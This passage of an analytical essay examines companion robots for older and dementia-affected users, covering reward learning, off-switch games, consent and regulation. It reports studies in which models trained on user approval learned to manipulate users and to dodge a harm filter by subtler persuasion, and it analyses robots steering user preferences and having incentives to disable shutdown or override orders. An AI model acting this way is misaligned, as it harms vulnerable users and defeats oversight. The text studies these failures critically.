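The experiment shows what this kind of training can produce, but not how common the problem is, since it involved no real users or robots. The model was small even by 2024 standards, although the same pattern appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Williams and colleagues also cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which training on human ratings led models to mislead their raters. They cite documented cases of companies collecting feedback from deployed systems and retraining on it.

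Memory may make flattery worse, one of the side effects *PersistBench* tests for. A robot that remembered its user and learned from her approval would have both the information to flatter her and a reward for doing so.

The maker could reduce the danger by paying strangers to rate the conversations. The model has no information about any particular rater, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. But the strangers would have to read or listen to what the widow said in her living room, so protecting her from manipulation this way would reduce her privacy.

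### A robot that changes what its user wants

In the cases discussed so far, the user's wishes stay the same and the robot serves them badly. A robot that stays with a user for years may also change those wishes.

Suppose a woman values an evening with her friends at 6 and one with her robot at 4. For months, the robot mentions the rain on nights when her friends are meeting, and it saves its best stories for those nights. In the end she values an evening with her friends at 3 and one with the robot at 9.

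| Values used | Evening with friends | Evening with the robot | Effect of staying in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her earlier values | 6 | 4 | −2 |
| Her later values | 3 | 9 | +6 |

If asked at the end, the user will truthfully say that she would rather stay in. Steering her looks good by her later values, even though it looks bad by the values she had before.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models such cases mathematically. Reinforcement learning usually assumes one fixed reward function, which scores every action. In this model, the score also depends on the person's "cognitive state" (her preferences, beliefs and emotions), which the machine's actions can change. Someone therefore has to choose which of the person's states to use when scoring the machine's actions.

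A robot scored at each moment by what she wants at that moment can still gain by steering her. Suppose the steering takes 20 evenings, during which she stays in and still values the robot at only 4. The robot scores 2 points less on each of those evenings than if she had spent it with friends, a loss of 40 in all. After that it scores 9 an evening instead of 6, so it recovers the loss in another 14 evenings. If it plans at least 34 evenings ahead, it will steer her. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for simple cases with two possible sets of values. If the changed person can be kept more satisfied on average than the original one, a machine that plans far enough ahead will always change her.

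A robot that planned only one evening ahead would not steer this woman, since 4 is less than 6. But pleading at bedtime brings a reward within minutes, so a short horizon would not prevent it. A longer horizon might, because a user who resents the pleading may stop using the robot. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, which attracts clicks but later loses users' trust. A maker therefore cannot solve the problem just by changing how far ahead the robot plans.

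Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose values count. The middle column below applies each to the woman and her friends, assuming her values would have stayed the same without the robot.

| Values that count | What the robot does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Those she holds at each moment | Steers her, if it plans 34 evenings ahead | Rewards changing her |
| Those she ends up with | Steers her | Ignores what she wanted before |
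| Those she started with | Leaves her alone | Holds her to wishes she may have outgrown |
| Those she would have had without the robot | Leaves her alone | Gives up on improving on them |
| Those she holds at each moment, with influence forbidden | Leaves her alone | May prevent the robot from doing much |
| Those she holds now, with no thought for later | Leaves her alone | Misses later harm |
| One set that somebody declares correct | Depends on the set | Somebody has to choose it |
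| All of them, so that no version of her would be worse off than without the robot | Leaves her alone | Often permits nothing |

Most of these rules protect her friendships, but they could also prevent welcome changes. Suppose a recently bereaved man gives sitting alone a value of 6 and going to a choir a value of 4. After months of encouragement from his robot, the values are 3 and 9. These are the same numbers as in the earlier example, but most people would be glad the robot had persisted. Carroll and colleagues make the same point by changing the story behind one of their examples so that the influence seems desirable. We can't tell from the numbers alone which changes are good, so a maker has to decide on moral grounds what the robot may encourage.

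A cautious maker could let the robot encourage only changes the user asked for beforehand, and never let it discourage users from seeing other people. The man could still ask for help getting out more, and the woman in the first example would keep her evenings with friends. Asking users every year whether they are still happy with the robot would not be enough, because a woman whose wishes the robot has already changed would say yes.

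This theoretical argument shows what a machine would have reason to do if it could change someone's preferences, but not how easily a robot could turn an 82-year-old against friends she has known for fifty years.

### Assistance games and the value of asking

All of these robots act as though their reward were correct. In an assistance game, the robot's goal is instead to satisfy a person's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are and has to learn about them from her actions.

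*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when a robot would let someone switch it off. A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its switch, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. A robot that is unsure what the person wants can learn from her decision to press the switch, which suggests that the robot was about to make a mistake.

In this model, the robot is considering an action whose value to the user is U. It can act at once, which is worth E[U], the average of the possible values, or do nothing, which is worth 0. It can also tell the user its plan and let her decide. If she judges perfectly, she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so asking her is worth E[max(U, 0)].

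Suppose the widow sounds sad one evening, and the robot could call her daughter. The robot estimates an 80% chance that the widow would be glad it called (U = +10) and a 20% chance that she would be humiliated (U = −20).

Acting unasked: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4

Asking first: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Asking is worth twice as much because she can stop the call when it would hurt her. With a user who judges perfectly, asking is worth at least as much as the better of acting and doing nothing, or in symbols, E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0). It is worth strictly more whenever the robot thinks the action could either help or hurt the user.

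The robot has to be uncertain for this to work, but it can be too uncertain to be useful. A robot with no information about its owner might ask her about every song and every reminder. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that exaggerating a robot's uncertainty made it more likely to defer but reduced its value to the user, and the loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

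### When the user misjudges

Real people make mistakes. Suppose the widow gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the call would be good or bad for her. Asking is then worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.2 × (−20) × e = 8 − 12e

If she is wrong one time in ten, asking is worth 6.8, well above 4. At e = 1/3, asking and acting are worth the same. If she is wrong more often than that, ringing without asking is worth more by the robot's own estimate. Above e = 2/3, asking would be worse than doing nothing.

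This example treats small and large mistakes as equally likely. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead model a person who is less likely to err when more is at stake. With their formula and the same values of U, the robot would stop asking once she wrongly refused about 37% of welcome calls and wrongly allowed about 26% of hurtful ones.

Their example of poor judgement is a toddler alone in a self-driving car, who should not have an off switch. They add that the argument would not apply to an adult with a physical disability. Dementia falls between these cases, and a user's lucidity can vary within a day. If the widow is wrong 10% of the time in the morning and 50% of the time in the evening, asking her is worth 6.8 in the morning and 2 in the evening. A robot that used her average error rate of 30% would value asking at 4.4 and ask her at both times, even when she was too confused to answer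 well.

The model leaves out other options, which is the only reason it appears to recommend acting without permission in the evening. The robot could ask her the next morning if the call can wait, or ask someone with authority to decide for her if it cannot. The model also gives no weight to her right to be asked, which she does not lose by sometimes choosing badly.

The cut-off also depends on how certain the robot is that she would welcome the call. At 95% certainty, it would stop asking once her error rate passed about 9.5%, instead of 33%. Personalisation is meant to make a robot more certain about its user, so it may ask less often the longer it has known her. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) similarly concludes that a robot has less reason to let a person switch it off if it is too certain what she wants and knows she is irrational.

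That certainty may be unjustified. Suppose the robot's profile gives 95%, the true figure is 80%, and the widow is wrong 20% of the time. The robot estimates that ringing unasked is worth 8.5 and asking 7.4, so it rings. At the true figure, ringing is worth 4 and asking 5.6. The robot may also have no independent way to measure her error rate. If it counts each refusal of something it recommended as a mistake, every disagreement will make it less likely to ask next time.

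### Objections to the off-switch result

The off-switch result depends on the robot having a reasonable model of its user. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed that programmers' errors in the reward model can remove the robot's incentive to follow a shutdown command. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a kind of assistance game. He argued for systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, for example that one small, verified component works correctly.

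*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines how much damage a faulty model of a person's preferences does. It proves that if the person sometimes gives bad orders, a robot with a correct model can do better by inferring what she wants than by obeying every order. In simulations with faulty models, a robot whose model left out something the person cared about disobeyed too often, while one whose model included irrelevant extra features was more obedient.

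Suppose a robot's profile of the widow covers her health, sleep and hobbies but not her grief. On the anniversary of her husband's death, she tells it to leave her alone. If no combination of preferences in its model can explain that order, the robot will treat it as a mistake and keep trying to cheer her up. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should err on the side of obedience until their models are better, which seems right for a companion whose user asks for quiet.

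Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, also questions the model's assumption about what the robot would learn, arguing that an AI agent might not value learning, or might not be certain to learn a person's actual preferences. For instance, if a widow says no to everything after eight o'clock because she is tired, a robot can learn little from her answers about whether she wants to speak to her daughter.

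Deference can also fail when the person is perfectly rational, if she and the robot know different things. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives an example in which someone wants help deleting files, but only she knows her computer's operating system version. The best plan in which the assistant always waits for her has a value of 1, while a plan in which it sometimes acts without waiting has a value of 1.75. A companion robot and its user also know different things, because the robot has its sensor records and she knows about parts of her life that it has never observed.

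*Human Control* (2023) sets out conditions under which a robot in an assistance game is guaranteed to shut down when it should. Among other things, the person must never request shutdown unnecessarily, and the robot must know what the person has observed. A confused woman who orders a helpful robot to switch off in the night would break the first condition.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another limitation of their model, in which the user's decision is the robot's only source of information about her wishes. A robot that could learn her wishes from another source might have a reason to disable its off switch, gather the information and then decide for itself. A personalised companion's stored profile is such a source.

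A more basic problem is that the robot can change its user's preferences. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reworks the model for people with limited rationality and restates the principle that human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about human preferences. If a robot has spent months persuading a woman to stay at home, her behaviour will indicate that she prefers staying at home. The robot can then defer to her completely while following preferences it created.

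The case for asking before a robot rings someone's daughter still holds despite these objections, but they are a reason not to rely on the same calculation for the off switch. A companion robot should have a physical switch that cuts the power whatever the software estimates, in line with Carey's call for one simple component that works. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) adds that the right shutdown behaviour may depend on the circumstances. A robot calling an ambulance might reasonably be allowed to finish the call, but that exception would not cover a robot that begs to stay on because its owner is going to bed.

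### Remedies and where researchers have tested them

Researchers have tested some remedies for harmful learning goals on language models or in simulations, and have used related methods on physical robots.

| Remedy | Tested or used on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adding safety examples to the training data (Williams and colleagues) | Language model with simulated users | Little improvement in the therapy conversations, even when they made up 75% of the data |
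| Removing conversations that a second model judges harmful (Williams and colleagues) | Language model with simulated users | Often helped, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation |
| Inferring preferences while erring towards obedience (Milli and colleagues) | Simulation | Beat blind obedience when the model of the person was right |
| Occasionally trying less favoured options | Gordon and colleagues' language-teaching robot | Worked as part of a teaching method |
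| Learning from therapists how much to help | CARESSER | Adjusted its help to each patient within a session |

In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the language model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to talk people out of the trip instead, for example by mentioning the weather at their destination. This is harder to detect than a lie. Adding safety examples improved the model's scores on standard tests, but the model still harmed susceptible users in the therapy conversations. A robot maker that relied on those scores could wrongly conclude that it had solved the problem.

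The two physical robots show that such methods can run outside simulation, but not that they would protect someone who lives with a companion robot for years. CARESSER is more relevant to over-helping than the other robot, because a therapist can hold back help for a patient's long-term good, whereas a robot rewarded for correct answers would have no incentive to.

Andriella and colleagues recommend several further measures but do not report testing them. The user should be able to ask why the robot did something, and to pause or change its behaviour. A person should approve any action that might reduce her independence, such as an unnecessary reminder, before the robot takes it. Makers should also reward the robot for engagement that serves a purpose. A rehabilitation robot, for instance, could keep a patient interested by showing her how far she has progressed towards her own goals. They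 caution that a robot trying new behaviour can distress some users, such as autistic children, so it should introduce changes gradually and, where appropriate, with carers.

The maker can prevent pleading more simply by leaving it out of the behaviours the robot may choose from. The robot in the bedtime example could then only say goodnight, however its reward is defined. This is easy if the robot's farewells are scripted. If a language model writes them, the maker can replace its reply with a fixed goodnight whenever the user says she is leaving. But this works only for harms that the maker has foreseen, and the model that learned to mention the weather did harm that its filter did not catch.

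## Whose interests the robot should follow

Even a robot that never pleads and always asks before it phones anyone needs some standard of what is good for its user. The user's interests could mean what she asks for now, what she would endorse if she knew the facts and thought it over, or what is good for her health. These usually agree. When the widow asks for the radio, for example, she wants it, would still want it on reflection, and isn't harmed by it.

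A user's request, her considered wish and her health can conflict. On a cold evening, she may tell the robot to forget about her walk and regret it the next day. Her request then conflicts with her considered wish. If she has smoked for sixty years, knows the risks and wants to continue, her request and her considered wish agree, but both conflict with her health. A robot that nags her to stop is following her doctor's idea of what is good for her. A competent adult is entitled to make that choice, so the robot should normally put her considered wish first.

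Dementia makes it harder to find out what a person wants on reflection, but it rarely removes their wishes altogether. Kubota and colleagues separate agent autonomy, the ability to carry out one's decisions, from choice autonomy, the ability to express what one wants. A woman who can no longer run a bath may still be able to say that she prefers one in the evening. *How to respond to resistiveness towards assistive technologies among persons with dementia* (Nordgren, 2017) adopts Agich's related idea that respecting people who depend on others means helping them keep their sense of who they are. On this view, carers may influence a person's decisions, which is realistic but could also excuse a lot of bossiness, so it matters how they do it.

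### The woman who wanted popsicles

A caregiver told Kubota's research group about a woman with dementia, diabetes and cancer who was feeling ill and wanted to eat only popsicles, more than ten a day. The popsicles gave her joy, but so many upset her stomach and were bad for her blood sugar. Caregivers in the study suggested a robot could "be the bad guy" and refuse her requests so the caregiver didn't have to.

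In the study in which families built foam robots, caregivers found it hard to take freedoms away from people they loved, according to *Assistive robots for the social management of health* (Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz, 2020). They wanted the robot to act as a neutral third party that would make the person take medication, exercise or stop eating unhealthy things. The set-up may have encouraged such requests. According to UC San Diego, the researchers and social workers supplied design scenarios that included preventing someone from driving and getting them to bathe.

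A robot that refuses a mother popsicles on her daughter's instructions is not neutral, because the daughter has made the decision and the mother blames the robot. This may spare an exhausted daughter a quarrel, which has some value. But the mother can no longer argue with the person who decided, and she may be less willing to listen when the same robot reminds her to take her tablets.

The robot could follow one of four policies. The entries below are reasoned judgements, since nobody has tested these policies on this case.

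| Policy | Her health | Her choice | Her trust in the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey | The stomach upsets and poor blood sugar continue | She gets what she asks for | Probably stays high |
| Refuse | Improves if she can't get popsicles elsewhere and eats something else | The robot overrides her | May fall, and affect other advice |
| Explain or distract | Improves if it works | An explanation leaves the choice with her, but a distraction steers her | Survives an honest explanation, but may suffer if she notices a trick |
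| Call a person | Depends on who answers and how soon | Someone who knows her can consider her wishes | May fall if she feels that the robot has reported her |

Kubota and colleagues cite Sharkey and Sharkey's suggestion that giving older people ultimate control of a robot would support their autonomy and protect their privacy. But a robot that always waits for permission could not intervene when someone climbs on an unsteady chair. Sharkey and Sharkey also consider robots that supervise people and prevent dangerous actions, but warn that restraining people could gradually lead to "authoritarian robotics". Unlike a fall from a chair, which takes a second, the harm from eating popsicles builds up over a day, which leaves time to involve a person.

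Refusing may not work, because a tabletop robot can decline to order more popsicles but can't stop her from opening the freezer. If the robot explains, she may not listen to, understand or believe it. A personalised robot might be good at distracting her because it knows what she enjoys, but Kubota and colleagues acknowledge that distraction also restricts her autonomy. Calling a caregiver every time would mean more than ten calls a day to someone who wanted fewer of these conversations.

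The best policy is probably a combination. Her family and doctor could agree on a plan with her on one of her better days, perhaps with smaller popsicles. The robot could then say, "You've had four today, and they've been upsetting your stomach. Shall we put some music on?" It would call someone only if she became distressed or refused all other food. The plan should also depend on how ill she is, which isn't stated in the published account. If she is dying of cancer, the pleasure may matter more than her blood sugar.

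Kubota and colleagues expect people to want robots to put health and safety before autonomy, as people often want human carers to do. This priority is reasonable for the unsteady chair, but as a general rule it would let a small health benefit outweigh something she cares about a great deal.

### How hard to push

Nordgren lists eight ways to influence someone with dementia who refuses care, from mildest to strongest: information suited to the person's level of understanding, rephrasing the question, rational argument, nudging, a reward, an appeal to the doctor's authority, deception and coercion. Nudging means presenting the same options differently. For example, a relative who wants a woman with dementia to get some fresh air might invite her to look at the roses and advise on pruning them.

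The first three methods put no pressure on her. Nordgren thinks nudges and modest rewards can be justified too, but would appeal to the doctor's authority only in some cases of more advanced dementia. Deception and coercion are last resorts. By this ranking, a robot that always used a doctor's voice to get someone to take pills would start with one of the stronger methods, before anyone knew whether a plain explanation would work that day.

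He also argues that carers should accept a "no" by default, and that they have less reason to overcome a refusal of a device than a refusal of food or medicine. Most devices are useful extras, and pressure is especially hard to justify if the person or their family has to pay. For robots in particular, he rules out deception and probably coercion, because more help from human carers would be better. If the widow doesn't want a companion robot, her daughter may explain its benefits and offer a trial, but she shouldn't install it against her mother's will.

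### Cameras, reports and remote control

The widow's daughter may want a camera in the robot to check whether her mother has fallen, while her mother may not want anyone to see her in her nightdress. Both wishes are reasonable, and a less intrusive device may satisfy them. Nordgren points out that a floor or motion sensor can report a fall without showing everything else a person does, and that blurring a video makes it less intrusive. He is more worried about devices that alert the family when someone leaves a set area, because the family would also learn of a trip to the pub.

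Families are not the best judges of how much surveillance is acceptable. *Ethical concerns with the use of intelligent assistive technology* (Wangmo, Lipps and colleagues, 2019) cites a study in which carers, who were not under surveillance themselves, generally accepted home surveillance of people with dementia, though they recognised the privacy problem. Some of the professionals Wangmo and colleagues interviewed wanted to limit data collection to what care requires.

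A companion robot's user may also tell it things she wants kept from her family. She may complain about her daughter or mention that she is thinking of changing her will, and a summary sent to her daughter could reveal this. But it would also be dangerous for the robot to report nothing, since she might tell it about chest pain or a wish to die. She and her family could agree beforehand that the robot will report falls, missed medicine and signs of urgent danger, but no other conversation. She should also be able to see what it has sent.

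Remote control needs similar limits. If the widow's daughter can switch on the camera or speak through the robot without warning, the widow can never be sure she is alone. The robot should ring like a telephone and wait for her to answer. An exception for emergencies would be sensible, such as when a sensor detects a fall and she doesn't respond.

### Loyalty to the user

The maker's interests are harder to see than the daughter's, because the maker is never in the room. In *AI loyalty*, Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020) propose that a personal AI should be loyal to its user, as people expect a doctor, lawyer or financial adviser to be. They define an AI system as loyal to the degree that its design minimises conflicts of interest, makes any remaining conflicts obvious, and puts the user's interests first. They add that an AI could be more loyal than a professional because it has no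 salary or pride of its own. This is true of the software, but its maker has revenue to protect, so the maker's loyalty is what matters.

Under their criteria, a loyal robot would not base a meal kit recommendation on the commission the robot's maker earns. Users or auditors could also inspect the robot's goals. They argue that disclosing the commission would not be enough, because companies tend either to bury such notices in terms nobody reads or to show so many that people dismiss them.

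Loyalty to one person can harm others. Aguirre and colleagues discuss an example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a man has accidentally arranged dinner with the secretary-general for the same night as his anniversary dinner with his wife. His assistant solves the problem by delaying the secretary-general's plane. Aguirre and colleagues reply that a truly loyal assistant would share its user's regard for other people, within firm ethical limits. A companion robot could face a more ordinary version of this conflict if the widow hadn't taken her tablets and told it to assure her daughter that she had. The robot should not lie for her, but it could keep quiet out of loyalty unless the missed dose was dangerous.

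Aguirre and colleagues also propose changing how makers earn money. A conflict of interest is likely if a maker's revenue depends on what the assistant does, such as which products it recommends. They think makers can avoid this by charging for the assistant itself, through the device's price or a subscription, but they worry that only people who can afford it would then get a loyal assistant.

ElliQ's subscription seems to fit this model, since the fee is the same however long owners talk to the robot. A subscription removes one reason for the maker to sell owners things through the robot, but the maker still benefits from making them dependent, because attached owners are more likely to renew.

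### Whether a company can serve two masters

A fiduciary, such as a trustee, has a duty to act for another person's benefit. The legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed that the law treat companies such as Facebook and Google as "information fiduciaries", with duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty towards the people whose data they hold.

Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, object that these companies' directors already owe duties to shareholders. *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, quotes their conclusion that the model would solve at most a small fraction of the problems with online platforms, and that even this would require weakening the directors' duties, the principles of fiduciary law, or both. Piety, in *Radical Skepticism About Information Fiduciaries*, agrees that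 the conflict between duties to shareholders and duties to users is fundamental.

Suppose a company has 10,000 robots on $700 subscriptions, and a clingier personality would raise the renewal rate by five percentage points. That would bring in another $350,000 a year. A director who turned this down for the users' sake would have to explain the decision to shareholders.

One reply to the claim that duties to shareholders and users can't coexist is that directors have to pursue profit within the law. They may not sell a toy that catches fire, even if shareholders would gain. If the law required loyalty to users, respecting it would be part of the directors' job. This resolves the conflict only if loyalty is a legal requirement rather than a voluntary promise, and a company might still do as little as it could get away with.

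Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, responds by narrowing the proposal to AI systems that people use over long periods and come to rely on, and whose design presents them as acting for the user. Companions are among the clearest cases. In his account, loyalty allows a maker to profit but not to put its own interests above the user's. The maker must eliminate a conflict of interest if it can. Otherwise it must neutralise the conflict, for instance by separating the staff responsible for engagement from those who design the system's behaviour and letting outsiders review the system's training. If neither works, it must stop the conflicted activity.

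The maker can breach this duty without harming anyone. Lange compares the maker to a trustee who invests a client's money in a venture that she profits from. She has done wrong even if the investment succeeds, because the client was entitled to a decision made without that conflict of interest. A regulator or an auditor would therefore not have to wait for evidence that users had suffered before finding a robot maker in breach.

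Lange adds three other duties:

- Care requires the maker to look for harm that builds up too slowly for a user to notice, such as growing isolation.
- Candour requires it to tell users about important changes, and not to let the system express commitments that the company can't keep. A robot that promises to be there always would breach this duty if its maker could close the service next year.
- Good faith limits changes that the user never authorised, even well-meant ones. If the maker decides that all its robots should start urging their owners to exercise, it should usually let the owners choose.

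To show why candour matters, he cites research on the companion app Replika, whose active users reported feeling closer to it than to their closest human friend. After an undisclosed update changed how the companions behaved, the share of posts about mental health in a user community rose about fivefold.

The duty of care can conflict with privacy. Keeping a robot's record in the user's home protects her from data thieves, but the maker then can't search thousands of records for signs of harm. Lange accepts this limit if the maker chose local storage to protect privacy, but not if it did so to avoid finding out about harm. A maker could ease the conflict by asking volunteers to share limited data for safety checks.

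Khan and Pozen also fear that talk of fiduciaries will make people complacent about the power of large companies and lead lawmakers to abandon stronger regulation too early. Lange recognises a similar danger, that developers will adopt a few of his measures and claim to have complied.

His account also assumes that users engage voluntarily, and it doesn't settle what to do when their interests conflict. Both issues are central to companion robots. Often one person pays for the robot, another talks to it, and perhaps an agency chose it. Legal practice offers a sensible model. A father can pay for his son's lawyer, but the son is still the client. Similarly, a robot's maker should owe its loyalty to the person the robot is meant to serve, even if someone else pays for it.

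### Interests that change with the relationship

A robot that follows its user's wishes could still go wrong if living with it has changed those wishes. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, argue that designers usually treat a person's goals as stable and independent of the machine, when they are neither. They use "socioaffective alignment" to describe how an AI system behaves within the social and psychological world that it and its user create together, where each influences the other.

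Much of the debate about AI and values concerns conflicts between people, like one between the widow and her daughter. Kirk and colleagues draw attention to conflicts within one person. The widow may have to choose between comfort tonight and her well-being next year, or between the robot's company and the effort of keeping up with friends.

Kirk and colleagues expect these conflicts to intensify as AI systems come to feel like partners in a relationship. In human relationships, what each person does affects the other, neither is easily replaceable, and past encounters shape later ones. Personalisation can give users the impression that all three are true of their relationship with an AI system. Kirk and colleagues hold that the user's perception is what matters, since even a one-sided relationship can affect her behaviour and well-being.

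Even a robot that follows its user's considered wishes may therefore be following wishes it helped to form, a problem that also appears in formal models of changing preferences. Kirk and colleagues connect this problem to the psychology of relationships and to basic psychological needs, which give a standard partly independent of what the user currently says she wants.

They also note that surprisingly little research has measured these effects. In the meantime, before the robot arrives, a family could write down what the user hopes it will do for her, including whom she wants to keep seeing. A friend or care worker could go through the list with her once a year. If she has stopped seeing people, she may have changed her mind for good reasons, but someone other than the robot should ask her.

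### Consent when capacity declines

To consent to a robot, a person has to understand roughly what it does and agree freely. This is difficult with a personalised robot because it keeps collecting information for years, and the person's ability to understand may decline in that time. Nordgren notes that competence also varies with the task. A woman may be able to decide whether she wants a robot in her kitchen, but not whether to let its maker train software on her voice. Her family should therefore ask her about each separately.

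Kubota and colleagues describe three sources of consent and say that combining them may protect people best. A person who still has the capacity to consent can do so directly. She can also write an advance directive, which records what she would want if she lost that capacity. Otherwise a substitute decision-maker can decide for her. Palmier, Rigaud and colleagues (2024), in *Identification of Ethical Issues and Practice Recommendations*, reviewed 25 publications on robots and similar systems that coach older people about their health. They recommend all three sources, and say carers should also renew consent regularly and check that the system still serves the user.

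Wangmo and colleagues interviewed 20 researchers and health professionals in Switzerland, Germany and Italy, most of whom favoured advance directives. One gave the example of stating, while healthy, whether you would want to be found if you got lost in a forest. People can answer that question years ahead, but a woman who wrote a directive in 2016 could hardly have foreseen a doll that talks using a language model, perhaps in her daughter's voice. A directive will stay relevant longer if people write about what they care about instead of particular products. They could state who may watch them on camera, who may hear recordings, and whether a machine may pretend to be someone they know.

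A substitute decision-maker should choose what the user would have wanted, as some interviewees said, and needs to know what the robot does. But the substitute may be the daughter who wants the camera. Palmier and colleagues list tensions with such representatives as an ethical concern. If the daughter will receive the robot's reports, someone else should also have a say in whether it sends them.

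Past and present wishes can conflict too. Nordgren quotes guidance from the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, that neither automatically takes precedence. Carers should consider how strong the wishes are, how important the decision is and how much distress it is causing. Suppose a woman never wanted a machine to fool her, but a robot cat now calms her. Her carers can let her keep it and still respect part of her earlier wish by never telling her it is alive.

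Consent also has to continue after the user first agrees. Kubota and colleagues recommend "ongoing consent", in which the robot or its operators ask again at several points, with pictures or gestures if words no longer work. The user can withdraw at any time by saying so or showing distress. One of Wangmo and colleagues' interviewees said that if someone with dementia says "I don't like this robot", that is a decision others must respect.

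Distress is hard to interpret. A woman who cries when the robot speaks may dislike it, but she may also be tired or in pain. Her carer should take the robot away first and look for the cause afterwards. If she is upset again when it returns another day, the carer should treat this as withdrawing her agreement to use it. A companion robot is rarely essential, so removing it by mistake for an afternoon usually does less harm than leaving her with something that frightens her.

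The robot should not decide alone whether a user with dementia still consents. Software that reads faces can be less accurate for people with dementia, and the robot's maker loses a customer whenever the robot concludes that she has withdrawn consent. A lack of distress doesn't prove consent, because she may be apathetic or polite. Crying when the robot leaves shows that she is attached to it, but she may still not agree to its recordings.

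Kubota and colleagues suggest that a robot's long record of a user's choices could help clinicians assess her competence. It might, but a user who accepted the robot for company would then find its record being used as evidence about whether she may make her own decisions. This use needs separate consent, preferably while she can still give it.

### Who answers for harm

Kubota and colleagues give an example of a robot that learns from people who disagree. A woman with dementia enjoys baking, her caregiver doesn't want her to use the oven, and a clinician suggests that she avoid desserts.

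Suppose the robot adds a point to an activity whenever someone approves of it and subtracts one whenever someone objects. In a month, the woman praises baking nine times, the caregiver objects twice and the clinician objects once. Baking scores 9 − 3 = 6, so the robot suggests it, and she burns her hand on the oven. Because the scheme counts every comment equally, the views of the person who talks to the robot most can outweigh a safety warning.

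Some writers would hold the robot itself responsible, but others call this meaningless because a machine can't understand the consequences of its actions. Still others blame users, since they supervise the robot and it learns from them. Kubota and colleagues reject this and use Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which a person with little control is blamed. Blaming this caregiver for the robot's suggestion would be an example, because she had warned it twice.

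The maker bears most of the responsibility for the robot's suggestion to bake that afternoon. Nobody could have predicted that particular suggestion, but the maker could easily have foreseen that counting approvals would sometimes override a warning. This makes the case a weaker example than it looks of the "responsibility gap" that some argue arises because a robot that learns can act in ways that neither its programmers nor its users foresaw. The maker should have treated the caregiver's warning as a limit, or had the robot ask a person to settle the disagreement.

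Lange's principle that duties follow control, and are shared when control is shared, helps assign the remaining responsibility. The caregiver may be partly responsible for the burn if she knew that her mother could not use the oven safely and left it switched on at the wall. The clinician's advice was about sugar, so it is unrelated to the burn. An agency that supplied the robot would share the blame if it knew about the scoring scheme and said nothing. Whether a court would hold any of them liable is a separate question.

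To sort this out after an accident, investigators need a record of who told the robot what. Kubota and colleagues also describe a growing emphasis on "responsible robotics", under which an organisation identifies the ethical problems its robot may cause and names the people who must resolve them. Naming them in advance is more useful than assigning blame afterwards, because a named person has a reason to fix the scoring scheme before anyone gets hurt.

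A person can be injured without anyone having done wrong. If the woman was thinking clearly that day, understood that the oven was hot and wanted to bake anyway, the burn may have resulted from a choice she was entitled to make.

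## What laws and standards require

Companion robots are subject to ordinary laws on consumer sales, personal data and defective products. They may also fall under newer laws on AI companions, though lawmakers wrote most of these with chatbots in mind. China wants to write a mandatory ethics standard for humanoid robots.

### China's planned standard for humanoid robots

China's industry ministry announced its plan for a standard on the ethical design of humanoid robots on 2 December 2026 and invited comments from 3 to 9 December. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, a report by the state news agency Xinhua, describe a consultation on a plan to write the standard, although Eastern Eye called the proposals draft standards. N1's *Kina uvodi obavezne etičke standarde za humanoidne robote* (2026) adds that the drafters would have 18 months, so the standard might not be ready before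 mid-2028.

Under the plan, a humanoid would have to indicate that it is a robot the whole time it is switched on. Its user could turn off its emotional mode with one touch and would have to actively confirm any intimate physical contact. The standard would limit "excessive" emotional companionship and forbid makers from encouraging emotional dependence. It would also require informed consent to data collection, automatic protection in private settings, encryption of biometric data such as face scans, and deletion within set time limits. When a robot is scrapped, its data would have to be permanently destroyed.

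News reports differ on what the identification rule requires. Xinhua's wording implies a continuous signal, which a light or badge could provide. Eastern Eye describes an announcement each time the robot is switched on, plus periodic reminders. A spoken reminder would interrupt the user, so it would be harder to ignore than a badge.

The drafters still have to decide what counts as excessive companionship. Someone with a busy social life might find a robot that starts a conversation every few hours excessive, while someone who sees nobody might welcome it. The rule on scrapped robots also would not cover a robot that an agency passes to another client. El Comercio's *China lanzará ley para limitar el “acompañamiento emocional excesivo” de robots humanoides* reports that the standard would also require deletion at the user's request, but a user who has died or has severe dementia can't make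 that request.

The standard would cover only humanoids. It would exclude PARO, a robotic seal, and ElliQ, which resembles a lamp, although people can become just as attached to them. The main drafters include UBTech, which makes the lifelike U1, and two other robot makers. These companies know what is technically feasible, but they also have an interest in a lenient definition of dependence.

### Guidelines on what a robot should optimise

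Two days before the industry ministry's announcement, China's science ministry published ethical guidelines for research and development on intelligent robots. According to *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发* (Wen, 2026), developers of robots meant for emotional interaction or long-term company must not optimise for longer use or stronger attachment. They must also assess the risk that users will find it hard to leave, and provide a way to end the relationship.

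This would rule out rewarding a robot for minutes of bedtime conversation, but it would not clearly rule out rewarding it for the user's approval. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, training on user approval taught a language model to encourage harmful behaviour in susceptible users, so a developer could follow the wording and still produce a manipulative robot. The guidelines separately tell developers of robots for children, older people and disabled people to guard against emotional manipulation, but this helps only if someone tests the robots for it.

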